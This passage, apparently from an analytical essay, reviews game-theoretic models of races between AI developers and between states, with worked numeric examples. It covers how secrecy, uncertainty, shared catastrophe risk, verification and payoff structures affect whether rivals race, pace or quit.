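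AI developers that expect an enormous prize are more like the low-cost firms, so this mechanism alone would rarely make them quit the race. A large prize could still make them more secretive. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very strong rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing interim breakthroughs, which slows innovation overall because others cannot build on them.

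### First or right

A developer with a promising result also has to decide when to act on it, by launching a product or, in AI, by letting a new system take over its research. Waiting would improve the result or provide more evidence, but a rival might act first. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms whose innovations become more valuable at random times. Each firm sees only its own progress, and the race ends when one of them patents its innovation.

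A firm fears a rival more the longer the rival goes without patenting. The firm knows that the rival's innovation is not yet good enough to patent, but the rival has had more time to improve it, so the next improvement is more likely to be the decisive one. Each firm therefore lowers the minimum value at which it will patent its own innovation as time passes. A rival's silence makes firms hurry in this model because both already have something they could patent, whereas in the models of growing pessimism it discourages them because it means nobody has succeeded.

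Suppose improvements arrive once a year on average, and their sizes follow an exponential distribution. A year of research costs a tenth of the value of an average improvement, the discount rate is 10%, and the loser gets nothing. A lone firm would patent once its innovation was worth 9 average improvements. By Hopenhayn and Squintani's formulas, two rivals would start with almost the same minimum, but lower it towards 0.8 of an average improvement as the race went on.

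If the firms could see each other's progress, they would rush from the beginning. Each would patent early to forestall the other, which would give the other reason to patent earlier still. In the example, the race would end by the time the combined value of the two innovations reached 1.6. Secrecy slows this cycle because neither firm can tell whether its rival is close to acting. As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, not knowing a rival's position makes competitors less hasty, though this effect weakens with time.

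*Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* describes a similar problem for two firms that are unsure whether their project works at all. They gather evidence in secret and then either launch or abandon the project. The first to launch earns more, but launching one that doesn't work loses money. The article calls this a strategic Wald problem, after the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied how long to keep collecting evidence before deciding.

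Suppose launching a good project earns 1 and launching a bad one loses 1. A firm that launches second gets 0.7 less, and if both launch together, each gets 0.5 less. Research costs 0.025 a year. If the project is good, research finds proof of that at a rate of 0.6 a year, and if it is bad, at a rate of 0.8. A firm with no rival would keep looking for proof until it was 97% sure the project was good. Two rivals may both launch immediately if they are initially at least 86% sure. Each launches because it expects the other to, and doing research first would only make it launch second.

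Rivals that are less confident at the start do some research and then launch at a random moment, since a predictable date would let the other move just before it. A firm about to launch should also worry about why its rival has not. The rival may have found proof that the project fails and quietly abandoned it, so being first is a bad sign. Economists call this the winner's curse. It makes each firm more cautious, but the fear of being second can outweigh that caution. According to Hussain, the Utah team announced cold fusion before verifying its initial experiment, because a rival team was rumoured to be close.

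More openness may not help if the winner takes everything. *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2025) studies equally placed firms competing to be the first to invest in a risky project. In a winner-take-all race, competition reduces the firms' expected gain to zero.

### What a release leaves out

AI developers learn about their rivals mainly from the models they release. Anyone can test a released model, compare its prices and see that its abilities are achievable, which is the kind of news in Choi's model. But a developer usually has a better model than the one it has released. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that leading companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was available internally for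 at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026.

If time horizons double every four months, a model six weeks ahead of the public one has a horizon about 27% longer, and a model six months ahead has one almost three times as long. Two developers whose released models look identical could therefore have unreleased models of very different ability, and neither could tell from the releases. As progress accelerates, the same delay before release hides a larger gain in ability. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that such delays also make agreements to slow down harder to sustain.

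Releases reveal even less about the self-improvement loop. A rival cannot see from a finished model how much of the research was done by AI, how many attempts failed, or whether gains are growing from one development cycle to the next. These facts bear most directly on how close the developer is to runaway self-improvement.

Outside assessors can see some of this hidden progress. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about how they used AI and how fast they were progressing. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) argues that regularly assessing a whole company is a much more promising way to judge the risk that its AI acts against the company's intentions than assessing one model at its release. If developers also learned from such assessments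 where their rivals stood, the effect on the race would depend on whether the developers were level or far apart.

A developer may also reveal its progress when it warns others about a danger. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it warned that the model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped defenders, but competitors also learned from it that Anthropic had a model able to find such vulnerabilities. In Ding's model, a warning proves only that the danger exists, and a rival has to guess from it how advanced the sender is. The rival speeds up if it thinks the sender is probably advanced but can still be caught, and is discouraged if the lead looks insurmountable.

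Advanced developers have the most to lose from a chase, so in Ding's model they keep quiet about dangers more often. Suppose 60% of developers that find a danger are advanced, and a rival will chase only if it thinks the sender of a warning is at least 40% likely to be advanced. Suppose also that a chase lowers an advanced developer's payoff by 3 and a less advanced one's by 1, and that issuing a warning adds 2 before any losses. Advanced developers then warn less than half as often as the others, and a rival speeds up in response to 43% of warnings. If a subsidy raises the value of warning from 2 to 3, developers issue 50% more warnings, but rivals speed up in response to 65% of them. A policy meant to bring out safety information would therefore intensify the race, even though rivals would still think the average sender 40% likely to be advanced.

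A developer that chooses when to release a model controls what it reveals, as Ding's sender does. If each developer releases a new model whenever a rival does, the public versions will tend to look nearly level even when the internal ones are not. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, competitors cut their precautions most when they believe a rival is level with them.

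## When crossing the threshold may be a disaster

In the races that Armstrong and colleagues describe, disaster happens because developers neglect precautions. A developer could also cause a disaster simply by building AI more capable than it can control. If nobody knows at what level of capability developers lose control, each advance may either bring more profit or cause a disaster that ends the race for everyone.

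### Where to stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. If the leading firm crosses an unknown threshold, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Only further progress can trigger the disaster, so firms that stop in time can keep earning from what they have built.

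The disaster rate in this model is f(c)/(1 − F(c)), the same formula that gave the chance, per unit of capability, of reaching an unknown self-improvement threshold. A firm without a rival should keep advancing as long as the percentage a small step adds to its profits is greater than the percentage chance that the step is fatal. A step that adds 2% to all future profits is worth a 1% chance of losing them, but not a 3% chance. The firm's impatience doesn't affect this choice, because the gain and the loss apply to the same future profits.

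To see the effect of uncertainty, suppose profits grow at a rate of 20% per unit of capability, and the disaster level is equally likely to be anywhere in a range centered on 5.

| Range of possible disaster levels | Level at which the firm stops | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 | Just below 5 | 0% |
| 4 to 6 | 4 | 0% |
| 2.5 to 7.5 | 2.5 | 0% |
| 1 to 9 | 4 | 38% |
| 0 to 10 | 5 | 50% |

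A little uncertainty makes the firm more cautious. If the threshold could lie only within a narrow range, each step into that range carries a high risk of disaster, so the firm stops at the edge. A wider range spreads the same danger over more steps, which makes the first steps worth the risk. With the widest range, the firm goes as far as it would if it knew exactly where the threshold was, but it has a 50% chance of causing a disaster on the way.

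An exponential prior with the same average gives a disaster rate of 0.2 at every level. A firm would stop at once if its profits grew slightly more slowly than 20% per unit, but if they grew slightly faster, it would never stop and disaster would be certain. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the disaster rate never falls as technology advances, which excludes a Pareto prior. Under the Pareto prior used earlier, the rate drops below 0.2 after level 5, so a firm that had survived that far would have no reason to stop.

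### How much further a rival pushes

When a firm has a rival, advancing also wins it customers. Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the leading firm ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting point. The upper limit is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it always believed the rival was about to stop. That belief makes further progress look more profitable than it is, because the rival is still advancing too.

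Neither firm goes past the upper limit. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it stop and then find that going on alone is no longer worth the risk.

The table applies the formulas to one of the paper's examples. The value of a firm's product grows at a rate of 30% per unit of capability. The disaster rate starts at 0.2 per unit and grows at a rate of 40%.

| Effect of a one-unit lead on a firm's market share relative to its rival's | Lower limit | Upper limit | Chance of disaster |
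|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 2.7 times as large | 1.9 | 3.5 | 44–78% |
| 7.4 times as large | 1.6 | 4.7 | 36–94% |

Competition for market share therefore makes disaster more likely in every case, by an amount that depends on how the firms coordinate. The lower limit falls in the last row because a firm far ahead already has nearly the whole market and gains little by going further.

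In this model, a more dangerous technology makes firms stop earlier. The opposite can happen if the danger continues after they stop, for example because existing AI systems could still escape control. A firm that already faces a high risk then has less of a future to protect, which Fudenberg and Koh call a "nothing left to lose" effect. In this case, a firm should stop when the proportional gain from another step falls to λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the disaster rate, λ′ is how fast it rises with capability, and r is the discount rate. Suppose the gain is 20%, r is 0.1 and λ′ is 0.05. The formula gives 25% when λ is 0.1, so the firm stops, but 10% when λ is 0.4, so it continues.

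### Noticing that a rival has stopped

If news travels slowly, a firm that stops first loses ground while its rival keeps advancing, and the risk of disaster continues until the rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh work out how slow the news has to be before two firms might race forever. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the disaster rate is constant and higher than α, racing forever is an equilibrium when the average delay in noticing is longer than

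(λ − α + β) / (rα)

In their example, λ is 1 per year, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and r is 0.1, and the delay needed is 15 years. Few developers could hide a halt for that long. But if λ is 0.55, β is 0.05 and the firms are very impatient, with r at 0.5, a delay of about five months is enough. Even when firms learn of a rival's halt sooner than this, each would rather be the second to stop, so both may go somewhat too far.

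Distrust is harder to overcome. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may never be willing to stop. In the first example, with an average delay of two years, both firms race until disaster if each puts the chance that the other is willing to stop below 9%. Between 9% and 17%, they might both stop immediately or both race until disaster. Above 17%, a firm has reason to stop first. At 50%, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 4%.

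These requirements are low because racing in that example brings disaster within a year on average. In the second example, the danger barely exceeds the profit from progress. Even if news takes only three months to arrive, the firms race until disaster unless each is at least 89% sure that the other is willing to stop.

Faster news can also make matters worse. Suppose that in the first example each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes three years on average to arrive, both might agree to stop at the same moment. If it takes one year, each firm is more tempted to keep racing until it sees that its rival has stopped, so the agreement fails and both race until disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below about six months.

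### Racing, pacing or either

A developer that stops for good gives up a great deal, so it may prefer to slow down instead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. Disaster can strike at any time while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, but not otherwise.

If both firms pace themselves to match safety, there is no risk, and profits grow at a rate of g(α − β). The future is then worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times current profits. If both race, profits grow at a rate of α − β but may end at any moment. With a constant disaster rate, the future is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) times current profits. Racing is worth more if

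λ < (1 − g)(α − β)

In that case, pacing cannot last indefinitely. Either firm could race alone and do at least as well as if both raced, because the risk would be the same and its rival would be weaker.

Above a second cutoff, (1 − g)α, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, because avoiding the risk is worth more than the lead it gives up. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. If the disaster rate rises as capability gets further ahead of safety, the same cutoffs apply to an effective rate, the constant rate that would make racing equally attractive.

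The table uses α = 0.2, β = 0.1, r = 0.3 and g = 0.5, all in yearly terms, so the cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.10. For firms that can see only the models their rivals have deployed, the last column gives the longest delay between building a model and deploying it at which they can still sustain pacing.

| Disaster rate while ahead of safety | Equilibrium if all progress is visible | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
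| 0.04 | Racing | None |
| 0.06 | Racing or pacing | 11 months |
| 0.075 | Racing or pacing | 2.7 years |
| 0.09 | Racing or pacing | 6.1 years |
| 0.12 | Pacing | Any |

A delay makes cheating more attractive because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. With hidden progress, racing also remains possible in every row of the table. Faster safety research helps more reliably. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.01 and 0.02, and with visible progress every row would be in the pacing region.

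The firms in this model know how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety, and racing would be more attractive if they didn't. If they know the disaster rate is 0.06, racing is worth 3.85 times current profits and pacing is worth 4, so they may pace. Now suppose the rate is equally likely to be zero or 0.12. Racing is worth 5 at the lower rate and 3.13 at the higher one, or 4.06 on average, so pacing breaks down even though the average rate is still 0.06. This happens because a firm can lose its future profits only once, so doubling the disaster rate less than doubles the expected loss.

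### Uncertainty about the winner

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion about uncertainty. In their model, two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. A state that pauses can still win. A catastrophe is possible only if the winner raced, in which case it has a 15% chance of happening and costs both states C. Without a catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the advantage of winning.

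Roussel and colleagues find that moderate technological uncertainty, which they write as σ, enlarges the zone in which pausing is rational. They describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their model it measures how much luck affects who wins. In their appendix, they calculate a state's chance of winning with the same formula as Emery-Xu and colleagues, with 1/σ as the decisiveness m. The two states' chances always add up to one, so one of them always builds superintelligence.

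Racing helps less when luck matters more. A state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 more lead. If the two states are otherwise equal, racing raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% when σ is 0.1, but only to 68% when σ is 0.2. The table gives the resulting thresholds for equal states when the winner takes everything.

| σ | Cost C above which a joint pause is stable | Cost C above which a state pauses even if its rival races |
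|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 53 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.3 |

Luck can also lead a state that is behind to pause. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. If σ is 0.1, the leader pauses but the follower races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. If σ is 0.2, both pause.

Real doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, by contrast, would not move the thresholds in the table. Suppose it is possible with probability q, and that if it is impossible, both states end up equally well off whatever they did. Then q scales every gain and loss from racing equally. Such doubt would discourage racing only if racing also had a downside that did not depend on whether superintelligence is possible, and this model has none.

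### The catastrophe that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of catastrophe does nothing to stop a race that has already begun. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. Deploying it costs I. It is safe with probability π, in which case it is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise, both players lose D. The leader's payoff is

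(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower's is

SπV − (1 − π)D

A player that fears preemption deploys as soon as leading is worth more than following. The term (1 − π)D is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them, leaving

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

If I is 10, π is 0.8 and the winner takes everything, players deploy once V reaches 12.5, however large D is. A player that weighed the catastrophe against its own gain would wait until V reached 37.5 if D were 100, or 262.5 if D were 1,000. Tan calls the range between the actual threshold and this higher one the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

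The cancellation requires the follower to face the same chance of catastrophe as the leader. A player that holds back must therefore be sure that its rival will deploy instead, immediately and no more safely. If the rival deploys only with probability q, nobody gains or loses when neither deploys, and the winner takes everything, then the value at which a player deploys is (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π.

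| Chance that the rival deploys if a player holds back | Value at which the player deploys if D = 100 | If D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 15 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 137.5 |
| 0% | 37.5 | 262.5 |

Even a 10% chance that the rival would also hold back triples the threshold when the catastrophe is large. The last row matches Tan's formula for a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not strike first can expect peace.

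Fear of catastrophe can instead speed up the race when a player believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. If the player thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, deploying first seems to make catastrophe less likely. With D at 100, this "saviour premium" is worth 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if the AI had no commercial value. Both players may have this motive at once, since each can believe that it is the more careful one.

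The model does not show how uncertainty affects this race. Tan lets V fluctuate at random, as in Weeds's model, but compares the values of leading and following at a single moment. As Tan acknowledges, the volatility of V appears in neither threshold, so a player would deploy at the same V however well it could predict the future. Tan leaves the value of waiting to later research.

Tan therefore disagrees with Roussel and colleagues more about danger than about uncertainty. In Roussel's model, a state that pauses makes catastrophe less likely because it may still win, and its AI would then be safe. If two equal states both race, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses and σ is 0.1, the risk falls to 12%, and if both pause it is zero. How bad a catastrophe would be therefore affects a state's choice. It would have no effect, as in Tan's model, if the risk were 15% whatever the state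 did.

Which assumption fits better depends on how close a rival is. A developer that expects another to deploy an equally risky system within days can do little to reduce the danger by waiting. Waiting does reduce the danger if the rival needs another year or would also slow down.

### A race in eighteen months

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much rivalry speeds up a takeoff. The takeoff starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three companies each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time but leaves the companies exposed to danger for longer.

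When the companies race, they spend 50% of their computing power on research, reach the threshold in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for all of them, chosen to maximise their joint profits, that share would drop to 0.06%. They would then take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

Gan explains the gap by asking how much an extra month would have to lower the disaster rate, added up over the whole takeoff, before the companies accepted it. Under a common rule, the reduction must be at least 0.0025 to make up for receiving the profits later. A racing company requires a reduction of 0.083. The requirement rises by 0.005 because the company counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and by 0.075 because it wants to win a commercial prize by arriving before its rivals.

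The share of the gap in catastrophe risk that is due to the contest for the prize depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, 91% of the gap disappears. If Gan first makes each company count all the danger it creates, removing the contest accounts for only 39%. Neither figure is the true share, because the contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects.

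| Assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and then sets the importance of arriving early at the level that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain an 18-month takeoff, not that rivalry causes one. No level of importance would produce the assumed spending if the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%. If the takeoff at full speed took 36 months, the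 common rule would lengthen it to 84 months.

Companies in Gan's model know exactly when they will reach the threshold, so chance affects only who wins the prize. In the main case, a year's head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. If each month of head start mattered half as much, the companies would take 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it mattered twice as much, they would take under 15 months and the chance would be 81%. As in Roussel's model, competitors slow down when a small lead is less likely to win them the prize.

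### Relying on uncertainty

Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, argues more broadly in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that uncertainty favours cooperation. Governments do not know which research methods will work next, what rivals are developing in secret, or what rivals have stolen. Drexler cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that went undetected in critical American infrastructure for years until 2023. More intelligence gathering or investment cannot remove these uncertainties, and automating AI research increases them.

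No government can be confident of winning an AI arms race, or of how much a technical lead would be worth in a war, and losing could threaten its existence. Drexler thinks the long-term benefits of advanced AI, by contrast, are fairly predictable and large enough for every side to gain. A government that weighs an uncertain victory against a more reliable shared benefit should prefer to cooperate.

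Drexler adds that ending the uncertainty could itself be dangerous. A side that believed it was losing, rightly or wrongly, might take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones. Drexler thinks continued doubt about who is ahead helps prevent this.

The models in this section suggest that a government unsure of winning may still race if its rival will race anyway, and that extra effort often changes the outcome most when the odds are even. Secrecy hides both who is ahead and whether a rival has kept its promise to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms that would both rather stop can race until disaster because neither trusts the other to stop. Tan likewise expects players to hurry when they do not know how close a rival is to deployment.

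Drexler proposes verification that shows whether each side is keeping an agreement without exposing the details of its technology. This would remove the uncertainty that prevents cooperation but keep the uncertainty that discourages a bid for victory. Removing only the first kind may be hard, because inspectors who monitor a rival's chips to confirm that it has stopped training also learn how much computing power it has. Tan warns that if monitoring revealed that one side was about to deploy, the other might rush out an unsafe system first. Verification is safer early on, when neither side is close to deployment and there is less to reveal.

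## Assumptions about payoffs that reverse the prediction

In the race that ended after 5.5 years of failure, the developers earned nothing before winning the prize, and a rival's victory was no worse for them than nobody winning. Changing those two payoffs can double the time a pessimistic developer stays in the race, or keep it there permanently.

### Fear of losing and income on the way

In this example, the rival never quits and the basic numbers stay the same: even odds that the breakthrough is feasible, a discovery rate λ of 0.2 a year if it is, a prize V of 1,000 and research costs c of 20 a year. The example also includes interim revenue m, the yearly income a developer earns from AI products while still racing, and a runner-up's loss D, which is how much worse off a developer is if a rival wins than if nobody does.

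A developer that stops now saves c − m a year, but the rival keeps working. If the breakthrough is feasible, the rival eventually makes it and the developer loses D. At a discount rate r, the expected present value of a loss that arrives at rate λ is λ/(r + λ) of its full size, or 80% if r is 0.05 and λ is 0.2.

A developer that works for one more moment, of length dt, pays (c − m)dt. With probability pλdt it wins in that moment, where p is its current belief that the breakthrough is feasible. It then collects V and also escapes the loss it would have faced after quitting, worth Dλ/(r + λ). The rival is as likely to win in that moment whether the developer works or not, so the rival's chance drops out of the comparison. The extra moment is worth its cost as long as

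pλ[V + Dλ/(r + λ)] > c − m

The exit belief is the value of p at which the two sides are equal:

(c − m) / (λ[V + Dλ/(r + λ)])

| Runner-up's loss D | Interim revenue m | Exit belief | Years until the developer quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 5.6% | 7.1 |
| 0 | 15 | 2.5% | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 1.4% | 10.7 |
| Any | 20 or more | None | Never |

In this example, revenue keeps the developer in the race longer than fear does. A loss as large as the prize adds 1.6 years, while revenue that covers three-quarters of the running cost adds 3.7. The loss, D, would have to be 3,750 to have the same effect as that revenue. Once revenue reaches the running cost, quitting saves no money, so the developer stays however pessimistic it becomes.

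Uncertainty shortens this race only because developers who are unsure how near the goal is become discouraged when they fail. Each row after the first weakens that effect, and the last row removes it. A developer whose revenue covers its costs might still spend less as it grew pessimistic, but it would not leave the race.

### If quitting might stop the rival

Fear of losing keeps a developer in the race only because its rival would continue if it quit. If each developer knew that the other would quit when its belief reached 10%, both would quit after 5.5 years, no matter how large D was. But if one rival never quits, because its products or a government fund its research, the other stays in for 7.1 years.

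Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has defended the assumption that rivals would carry on, saying that for the company to stop training models while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026). By contrast, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that no state is certain to race, and that a state which holds back makes its opponents substantially less likely to race.

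Their disagreement can change the direction in which fear pushes. Suppose that when a developer quits, the rival also stops for good with probability q. Staying in the race now has a new cost, because it keeps alive a rival that might win. In the exit rule, the λ/(r + λ) that multiplies D becomes

(1 − q)(r + 2λ)/(r + λ) − 1

which is negative when q is above λ/(r + 2λ), or 44% in the example. The table uses D = 1,000 and no interim revenue.

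| Chance that quitting also stops the rival | Exit belief | Years until the developer quits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6% | 7.1 |
| 25% | 7.4% | 6.3 |
| 44% | 10% | 5.5 |
| 75% | 22% | 3.1 |
| 100% | None | Leaves at once |

A developer that dreads losing therefore leaves sooner if it thinks others will follow than if it thinks it has no influence. Kaplan's assumption is probably closer to the truth for AI companies, because a company has several rivals and all of them would have to stop. If there were four rivals and each had an independent 60% chance of following, the chance that all four did would be only 13%. Two governments that together controlled most of the world's advanced computing might reasonably put q much higher.

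### How much the winner keeps

Those who expect an enormous prize think the winner could gain what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control over everyone else. They expect AI that can do nearly all work to speed up economic and technological progress, and that progress to bring military superiority.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step gives such power. AI at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military strength may also depend on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics may advance too slowly to build them quickly. The winner would then need a long lead, which rivals could prevent in several ways. They could train their own models on the answers of the leader's model (distillation) or steal the model itself. AI companies are generally thought to reach level two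 or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would withstand a determined, well-resourced state. Rivals could also sabotage or bomb data centres.

A proponent might reply that an intelligence explosion would outrun all these countermeasures. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that fast, careless progress also makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no government or company holds the advantage. This risk lowers the value of winning without making it any safer to lose. The argument would not persuade a government that thought it could keep control.

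How these doubts affect the race depends on who gets the part of the prize that the winner fails to keep. Suppose the winner keeps 600 of the original 1,000, there is no interim revenue, and the runner-up suffers no other loss.

| Who gets the other 400 | Exit belief | Years until the developer quits |
|---|---|---|
| The loser, if it is still racing | 10% | 5.5 |
| Nobody | 17% | 4.0 |
| The loser, even if it has quit | 36% | 1.5 |

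The top row is the same as when the winner takes everything. At any moment the developer is as likely to lose as to win, so 600 for winning and 400 for coming second are worth as much together as 1,000 for winning. Theft and distillation probably belong in this row, because a developer needs an active research programme to make good use of a copied model. Sabotage and loss of control belong in the middle row, since they destroy value. The bottom row would apply if the winner shared the benefits widely, as a company or government might promise to do. Such a promise would make quitting much easier if the others believed it.

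Sharing the prize has a stronger effect on sprinting. In the earlier game with ten possible half-years, a prize of 100 and sprints costing 4 each, not knowing the date raised a developer's expected spending from 4 to 22. If the winner instead gets 60 and the loser 40, being ahead is worth only 20. A developer that knows the date still sprints once and spends 4, but one that doesn't know it sprints only in the last two half-years, if the race lasts that long, so its expected spending is 1.2.

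Uncertainty about the date therefore reduces spending by 70% when the prize is split 60 to 40, whereas it multiplied spending when the winner took everything. With these numbers, uncertainty raises spending if the winner keeps more than 70% of the prize and lowers it if the winner keeps less than 66%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use their doubts to revise a table of payoffs between two states. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. A state that holds back while the other races gets 0. They reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on these payoffs racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other state races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

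Their case therefore depends on how much one side's choice to race influences the other's, which they acknowledge the table does not capture. With the same numbers, holding back is better if racing would make the rival more than one and a half times as likely to race, for example 70% likely instead of 40%. They warn against reading much into the exact values, but any payoffs ranked in the same order would raise the same question about influence.

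### How long a lead lasts

The winner's share of the prize depends on how long the follower takes to catch up. If the prize is a steady stream of profits that all go to the winner until the follower catches up and are split equally afterwards, a lead of T years gives the winner 1 − e^(−rT)/2 of the total value, where r is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5%, the winner gets 52% with a one-year lead and 61% with a five-year lead, and would need a lead of about ten years to get 70%. At a discount rate of 30%, a lead of less than two years would be enough to get 70%, because later profits count for much less.

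A takeoff might make catching up impossible, and the winner would then keep everything. But today's commercial leads look much shorter than ten years. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, helped by the popular GPT-6, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Huxiu. Two months later its successor, GPT-6.2, disappointed users, and growth stalled. The article reports that the share of spending on model APIs was 5.9%, compared with 23.9% at the same stage after GPT-6. Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon outperforms Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks, according to Deutscher's *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (2026).

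Distillation may be one reason. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules, and that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation. That share would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. This suggests that rivals value copying highly, but it doesn't show how many months of research copying saves them. Sales and benchmarks are also only indirect evidence of how long rivals take to catch up, since customers may switch because of price and developers hold back their best models.

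The effect of fast catch-up depends on when it happens. If rivals can close gaps within months before the threshold, they reach it almost level, which is when developers work hardest and cut the most precautions. If rivals could also catch up within months after the threshold, being first is worth little and developers have less reason to hurry. Developers have the strongest reasons to race when they expect close competition up to the threshold and a runaway lead beyond it. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so only theory supports the expectation that competition would change in this way.

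### Leaving and coming back

The exit rule treats quitting as permanent. This makes no difference in the basic model, because a developer that has paused only grows more pessimistic as its rival keeps failing, so it would never want to return. The assumption matters when a developer might receive good news after pausing and want to resume.

In one example, a developer's belief has dropped to 8%, below its exit belief of 10%. It has no interim revenue or runner-up's loss, and a public experiment will reveal in a year whether the breakthrough is feasible. Racing during that year loses 6 on average, counting the chance of an early win. If the experiment succeeds and nobody has won yet, being in the race is worth 400, which adds 20 to the developer's expected gain today. A developer that could never return would therefore keep racing, for a net gain of 14. One that could return for free would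 pause and gain 25, because it would avoid the year's loss and the prize would be more likely to remain unclaimed with only the rival working. Pausing is better unless returning costs more than about 175, or nearly nine years of research costs.

Irreversible spending can slow a race at the start, because a firm that cannot undo its investment has reason to wait before entering, as in Weeds's model. AI developers have already entered, so the difficulty of reversing course now gives them a reason to stay, which can prolong the race.

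Returning after a pause would probably be expensive. Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Deutscher reports that it took a $5 billion charge in the third quarter after unexpectedly high demand forced it to buy at short notice. A developer that paused would also risk losing researchers and its place in the queue for chips. The cost is uncertain, but nearly nine years of research spending seems too high unless even a short pause would leave the developer too far behind to catch up.

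Contracts also make quitting expensive. Anthropic must make minimum payments for years however much capacity it uses, while many of its customers pay by usage and can leave. In the exit rule, c includes only the costs that a developer would save by quitting. If the developer still owed half of its 20 a year after quitting, the exit belief would fall from 10% to 5% and it would stay for 7.4 years instead of 5.5.

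Anthropic's total commitments were $895.4 billion at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company could escape some of them. Its agreement with SpaceX is worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but Fried notes that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. A developer that left the race could also use its chips to serve customers or rent them out, though few others would want to rent them if the whole industry had become pessimistic.

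### Whether sales pay for research

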